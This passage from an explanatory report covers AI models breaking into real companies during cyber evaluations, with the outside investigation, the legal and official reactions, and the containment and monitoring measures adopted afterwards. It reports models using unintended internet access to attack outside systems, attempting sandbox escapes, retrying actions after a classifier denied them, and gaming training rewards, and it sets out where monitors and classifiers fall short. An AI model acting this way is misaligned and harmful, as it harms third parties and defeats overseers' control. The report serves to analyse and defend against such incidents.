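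Other critics think that talk of wayward models distracts from ordinary negligence. Ortutay reports that industry critics blame many of the summer's hacks on security lapses at the companies building the technology. Focusing on misalignment can make a careless test setup seem less important than it was. Those who suspected Anthropic of excusing its model in July had the opposite worry, because focusing on the open connection plays down the model's conduct.

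### METR's investigation

The main answer to the charge that Anthropic is investigating itself is its agreement with METR. In July Anthropic was only in talks with the organisation, and proposed giving it all the transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models. By 9 September they had signed an agreement with these terms:

- METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
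- METR can speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information.
- The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it by mutual agreement.

Access to other transcripts lets METR check Anthropic's search as well as its account of the known cases. METR is also due to examine the January incident.

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but an extension formally needs Anthropic's consent. METR also depends on the company for the models and records it is investigating. This is much better than no outside review, but METR cannot demand the evidence as a regulator could.

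Infosecurity Magazine noted that the day before the announcement, the *Financial Times* had revealed that Anthropic withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute before release. The British MP Liam Byrne said this raised serious questions. Withholding the model contrasted with Anthropic's willingness to let another outside evaluator examine its past incidents.

In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers had received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. The access may help with the incident investigation, but it is unclear whether the reviews are part of that investigation.

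Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. By early December, METR had published no findings on the Claude break-ins, and neither side had said whether the agreement had been extended. METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic was a separate piece of work. Google is not known to have arranged a comparable outside investigation of Gemini.

### Legal exposure and official reactions

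The Record raised the possibility of criminal liability under computer misuse laws, which in many countries make it a crime to break into a computer without permission. These laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are difficult to apply here. The people who started the tests thought the targets were fictional, and the models that chose real targets are not legal persons.

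The Record also pointed to data protection law, and saw legal risks for both Anthropic and the company Claude broke into in the Opus 4.7 incident. Claude took data from a live database, and under British and European rules an organisation would typically have to report a breach of that kind to regulators. The company could therefore have had to report an intrusion it had not noticed until Anthropic got in touch. Whether those rules apply depends partly on where the company and its users are, and Anthropic has disclosed neither.

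Anthropic did not immediately answer The Record's questions about its legal exposure. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular responded when asked whether law enforcement had contacted them. There is no public record of a prosecution, a regulator's penalty or a lawsuit over any of the seven break-ins.

Officials reacted within about a day of Anthropic's July report, mostly to the series of incidents as a whole. President Trump told reporters on 30 July that "we're looking at controls". The European Commission confirmed the next day that it had discussed the recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic.

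Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Anthropic's disclosure showed that legislators were right to require "mandatory capabilities testing of these advanced models", according to CTech. But the break-ins occurred during capability tests, so a law that required more tests without setting standards for containment could increase the number of such accidents.

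There is no agreed rule on when a laboratory must tell the public that a model has misbehaved, which helps explain why Anthropic and Google made opposite choices about similar events. After outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-known German wiki to exchange messages, OpenAI said in September that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that the company was working on a framework.

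Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responded that detection has to come first, because "you can't disclose what you can't see". Krell was talking about the wiki, but the same applies to these break-ins. A reporting rule would have made no difference before late July, because none of the companies it would have covered knew about them.

### The wider reviews reported in September

By late September the seven break-ins looked like a small part of a larger problem. On 26 September Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Four days later Ortutay's timeline for the Associated Press listed the Anthropic and Google cases alongside those at OpenAI and Meta.

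The figure of tens of thousands comes from unnamed sources and covers much more than breaking into companies. It includes successful and failed attempts to get around monitors or leave a sandbox. Some of the incidents occurred in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the laboratories.

Companies run so many tests that even a low rate of escape attempts can add up to a large total. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic found no other incident as severe as the four, but that does not rule out thousands of less severe ones.

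*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) treated the figure as a toll that had grown from the attack on Hugging Face. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, said the conduct might be illegal and complained that the Trump administration had done nothing about it. The word "toll" suggests tens of thousands of victims, which Mills's reporting does not support. But Marcus also asked about the incidents not included in "most", and neither laboratory had said how many of those had harmed someone.

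## What Anthropic and Google changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed them by the end of August, with stronger isolation, a live monitor and written rules for outside testers. It also fixed parts of its training. Google has said only that Irregular changed its testing. A sealed network would have prevented all seven break-ins, and most of the other measures would have made them less likely or ended them sooner.

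### New controls on Anthropic's own tests

During the pause, Anthropic could look for the faults without risking another break-in. Tests on its own infrastructure resumed first, and those run by outside firms followed under the new rules.

Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber evaluations into more strongly isolated sandboxes. It also has unreleased models try to break out of the software that separates these sandboxes from the rest of the machine, so that engineers can patch any weaknesses the models find. These changes mainly protect against escapes like the one in July, when OpenAI's models got out through an unknown flaw. Claude did not need to escape because its sandbox had been left connected to the internet, and a stronger sandbox would not have helped if it had been left connected too.

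A more relevant measure is to block outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it. Anthropic introduced this default on its own computing clusters as part of the security effort it began in April, which overlooked evaluations. The same default in Irregular's environments would have kept all four Claude models offline.

In response to the runs that nobody watched, Anthropic introduced a classifier, a program that labels a model's actions acceptable or unacceptable as they happen. It checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

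Detecting internet access would have mattered most in these incidents. The monitor could have ended the Mythos 5 run long before the model published its package. The Opus 4.7 attack was much faster, so an alert alone would probably have come too late, and the monitor's ability to block commands would have mattered too.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. If it wrongly stopped 1 run in 1,000, it would have raised about 141 false alarms over the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, compared with the six runs that contained real break-ins. People who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. In Anthropic's training, human reviewers have similarly dismissed some correct warnings about flawed tasks as false positives.

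Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring, the automated review of transcripts after a run, to most of its staff's use of its most advanced models as agents. This can't prevent a break-in, but it can shorten the time before a victim hears about it, which was about seven months for the owner of the machine in the January incident.

### The rules for outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It says it follows them too. In order, a tester should:

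1. Run the exercise in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the API, the interface through which the test software reaches the model, and the access keys should stay outside the sandbox.
2. Check this configuration before every evaluation.
3. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this closely, and the model should stop and report if it gets out.
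4. Confirm that the exercise is solvable in principle.
5. State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt, as instructions.
6. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

The first rule has an exception for evaluations that need the internet. Before running one, Anthropic and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

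The escape trial would have been more likely than a simple connection check to find the faults in Irregular's environments. Three of the four routes to the internet ran through login credentials or the machines under attack, where a model trying to get out might look. A trial of a few dozen actions could have missed the research model's route, though, because that model went online only after its target disappeared at action 486. Anthropic recommends a long trial, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Isolating the trial makes it safer, but it could then miss a fault that exists only in the live network.

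It seems the solvability check could have caught only the Mythos 5 exercise, which may have needed an imitation of PyPI. The research model's exercise would have passed, because its target was online at the start and shut down 24 hours later. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint broke its own exercise partway through, and Opus 4.7 may have failed to solve an exercise that was solvable. To cover the other cases, testers would have to keep checking during the run that the target is reachable.

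The fifth rule changes the kind of sentence a model reads. The following prompts are an illustration with invented wording:

Before the change, the instructions were "This is a simulation. You do not have internet access. Find the flag." After the change, they were "Attack only the machines listed below. Do not access the internet or any other machine, even if you find that you can."

If someone leaves the connection open, the first prompt becomes false, but the second still applies and gives the model a list to check addresses against. Instructions of this kind stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays but did not stop every model in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

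Anthropic's rules for testers don't include giving the model a working way to quit, although one would probably have stopped both the Opus 4.6 checkpoint and the research model. Anthropic published the rules nine days before it reported the evidence that it would have helped, and said it would keep refining the rules.

The rules also make the tester responsible for the escape trial and the solvability check, which is clearer than the arrangement with Irregular seems to have been. But they don't specify whether Anthropic will confirm the results itself or what happens to a firm that skips a step.

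Another gap is that, at the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing separate practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for purposes other than evaluation.

### Which safeguards would have caught the first three incidents

Anthropic ran several safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents to see which would have triggered. It reports that the new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour, but gives no figures. Anthropic built that monitor after finding these incidents, so a different kind of break-in would be a harder test.

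The other two safeguards were built for released models, which makes their results more informative about what would happen outside a test.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |

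The instructions alone were enough to trigger the cyber classifiers that filter released models, so Anthropic also tested the classifiers on the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

This is good evidence that someone using a released model would struggle to carry out such an attack. It helps little with cyber evaluations, because evaluators can hardly run them with these filters on.

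Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an auto mode that lets Claude work without asking permission for each step. A classifier checks proposed actions and denies those that look dangerous. A denial doesn't end the run, because the model receives the reason and can try something else.

A model's behaviour after a denial therefore matters as much as the denial rate. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action in a slightly different way, and the classifier blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack after a denial, but the classifier would seldom have blocked it in the first place. Anthropic suggests this is because the model's run looked like an ordinary CTF, which the classifier has instructions to allow.

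After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action. If denials came at random, any three consecutive actions would have a 29% chance of triggering this question for Mythos 5 (0.66³) and about a 1 in 2,900 chance for the research model (0.07³). Real denials probably cluster around the most dangerous steps, which would raise both figures, but the research model could still have taken many actions before auto mode asked its user. In an unattended evaluation, nobody would be there to answer.

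Anthropic expects auto mode would have prevented the harm in the Opus 4.7 incident and would have broadly succeeded against Mythos 5. Anthropic does not claim this for the research model. Mythos 5 said it believed it was in a simulation, which also misled one of the systems Anthropic uses to review transcripts.

### Repairs to training and new tests before release

Anthropic was already fixing problems in its training before anyone knew about the break-ins. In February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. The model had also learned to add too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the RL environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks.

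By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it in training again. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings, and Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

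After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL training environments for several weeks and added a version of the live monitor. A monitor needs more care in training than in testing, because if being caught lowers a model's score, the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the monitor to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

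These repairs address a suspected contributor to Claude's conduct. The return of the boundary tasks that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5 has the most direct evidence of any change, because a wider set of these tasks reduced biased reasoning in a copy of that model. Anthropic is expanding this training and says it will not make the same compromise between alignment and usability in more powerful models.

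Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its pre-release tests. It has now added its simulated CTF, sandbox tasks and imitation of the attack on Hugging Face to the standard set. It is also adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns and several agents working together. Opus 4.7 behaved as intended for about 1,800 actions, so a short test would have shown nothing wrong.

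A model may still notice that these tests are simulations. Anthropic's September report also sets no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead the company to hold back a model.

### What Google says it changed

Google has published almost nothing about its remedies. Heather Adkins told Sabin that Google had worked with its "training partner", evidently Irregular, on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes".

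The changes in that statement are Irregular's, and Adkins didn't say what they were. Adkins also didn't say whether Google now checks the isolation itself, watches runs live or writes its prompts differently. Google may have done all of this without announcing it, but outsiders have nothing specific enough to check.

The statement fits Google's view that Gemini acted appropriately, which leaves the test setup as the main thing to fix. But better testing at Irregular protects outsiders only when Irregular runs the test. Anthropic's rules apply to every firm that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so they would also cover a mistake by another supplier.

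Anthropic's own word is also the only evidence for most of its changes. But the changes are specific enough to check. An outside tester could say whether it had received the rules, and METR could ask to see the monitor working as part of its investigation. Google's statement includes much less that an investigator could follow up.

### What Irregular changed

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular had stopped letting any model go online during its tests and did not plan to restore access until it had a new process for containing the models. If this is right, it is the most important change for Gemini, because it removes the fault behind all three of its break-ins.

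The cut is probably temporary, because Irregular considers internet access essential to some tests. In its August statement, Irregular said it had disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed the logs, and was greatly expanding manual review of what models do. A new internal team will challenge its assumptions about containment.

CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the firm gave few details of its fixes. Alan Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", and pointed out that it had no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for judging whether they had worked.

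The Record also saw a possible contradiction in Irregular's plans, because the company says manual review is insufficient for so much data while making more manual review a main safeguard. The two positions are compatible if people check only what software has flagged. But existing tools flag so much in a hacking exercise that reviewers would still have a great deal to read.

Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing in August. On 3 November EconoTimes reported that it still had no publication date.

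### Shared standards since September

Government agencies have published guidance faster than Irregular. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The practices overlap heavily with Anthropic's rules. The agencies advise developers to give agents a clear scope, limit network access to an approved list where possible, and be able to stop an agent quickly. They also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, which is close to what happened in the Claude incidents.

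The US practices go further than Anthropic's rules on what developers should do after an accident. They call on developers to verify containment before restarting, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also define a "control incident" by what an agent does without instructions, whether or not it affects anyone outside. Gemini's break-ins seem to qualify, even though the model stopped. But the guidance allows for differences in severity, so it does not make clear what Google should have published.

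A second category, the "near-miss", covers events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. An exercise accidentally connected to the internet could count even if the model never used the connection. Tracking near-misses would give laboratories a chance to find a fault like Irregular's before a model attacked someone.

The UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design. These remedies are similar to Anthropic's, although the institute had deliberately given its models internet access.

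The AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that it wanted to work with industry to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limiting an agent's permissions and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. Tighter permissions could have kept Mythos 5 offline, because it reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise.

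None of this guidance is binding. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". On that view, the laboratories and Irregular needed to apply ordinary practice more carefully, and new guidance will help only if someone checks that testers follow it.

### Which measures would have prevented the break-ins

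The table below shows whether each measure, working alone and as intended, would have kept Claude out of the outside systems. The answers are judgements based on Anthropic's timelines and experiments.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model | Opus 4.6 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live monitor that ends the run | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Likely, but untested |
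| Scope written as instructions | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Check that the exercise is solvable | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Working way to quit (not in the August rules) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Review of transcripts afterwards | No | No | No | No |

Isolation is the only measure that works regardless of what the model believes or decides. It is also the only one whose effect on Gemini is clear, because Google has not published how Gemini reasoned or what its prompt contained.

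Transcript review cannot prevent an incident in the run being reviewed, but it could have prevented later incidents. The January incident came at least two months before any of the other six. If Anthropic had read that transcript promptly and told Irregular about the open connection, the two companies could have fixed the fault before Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, the research model or Gemini went online.

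Isolation also has limits. It can't protect outsiders in a test that needs the internet, and OpenAI's models have already broken out of a sandbox. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents of this kind today, but says this may change as models improve. When isolation fails or can't be used, protection depends on the live monitor and on the model's willingness to stop, which was still unreliable in Anthropic's simulations of its newest models.
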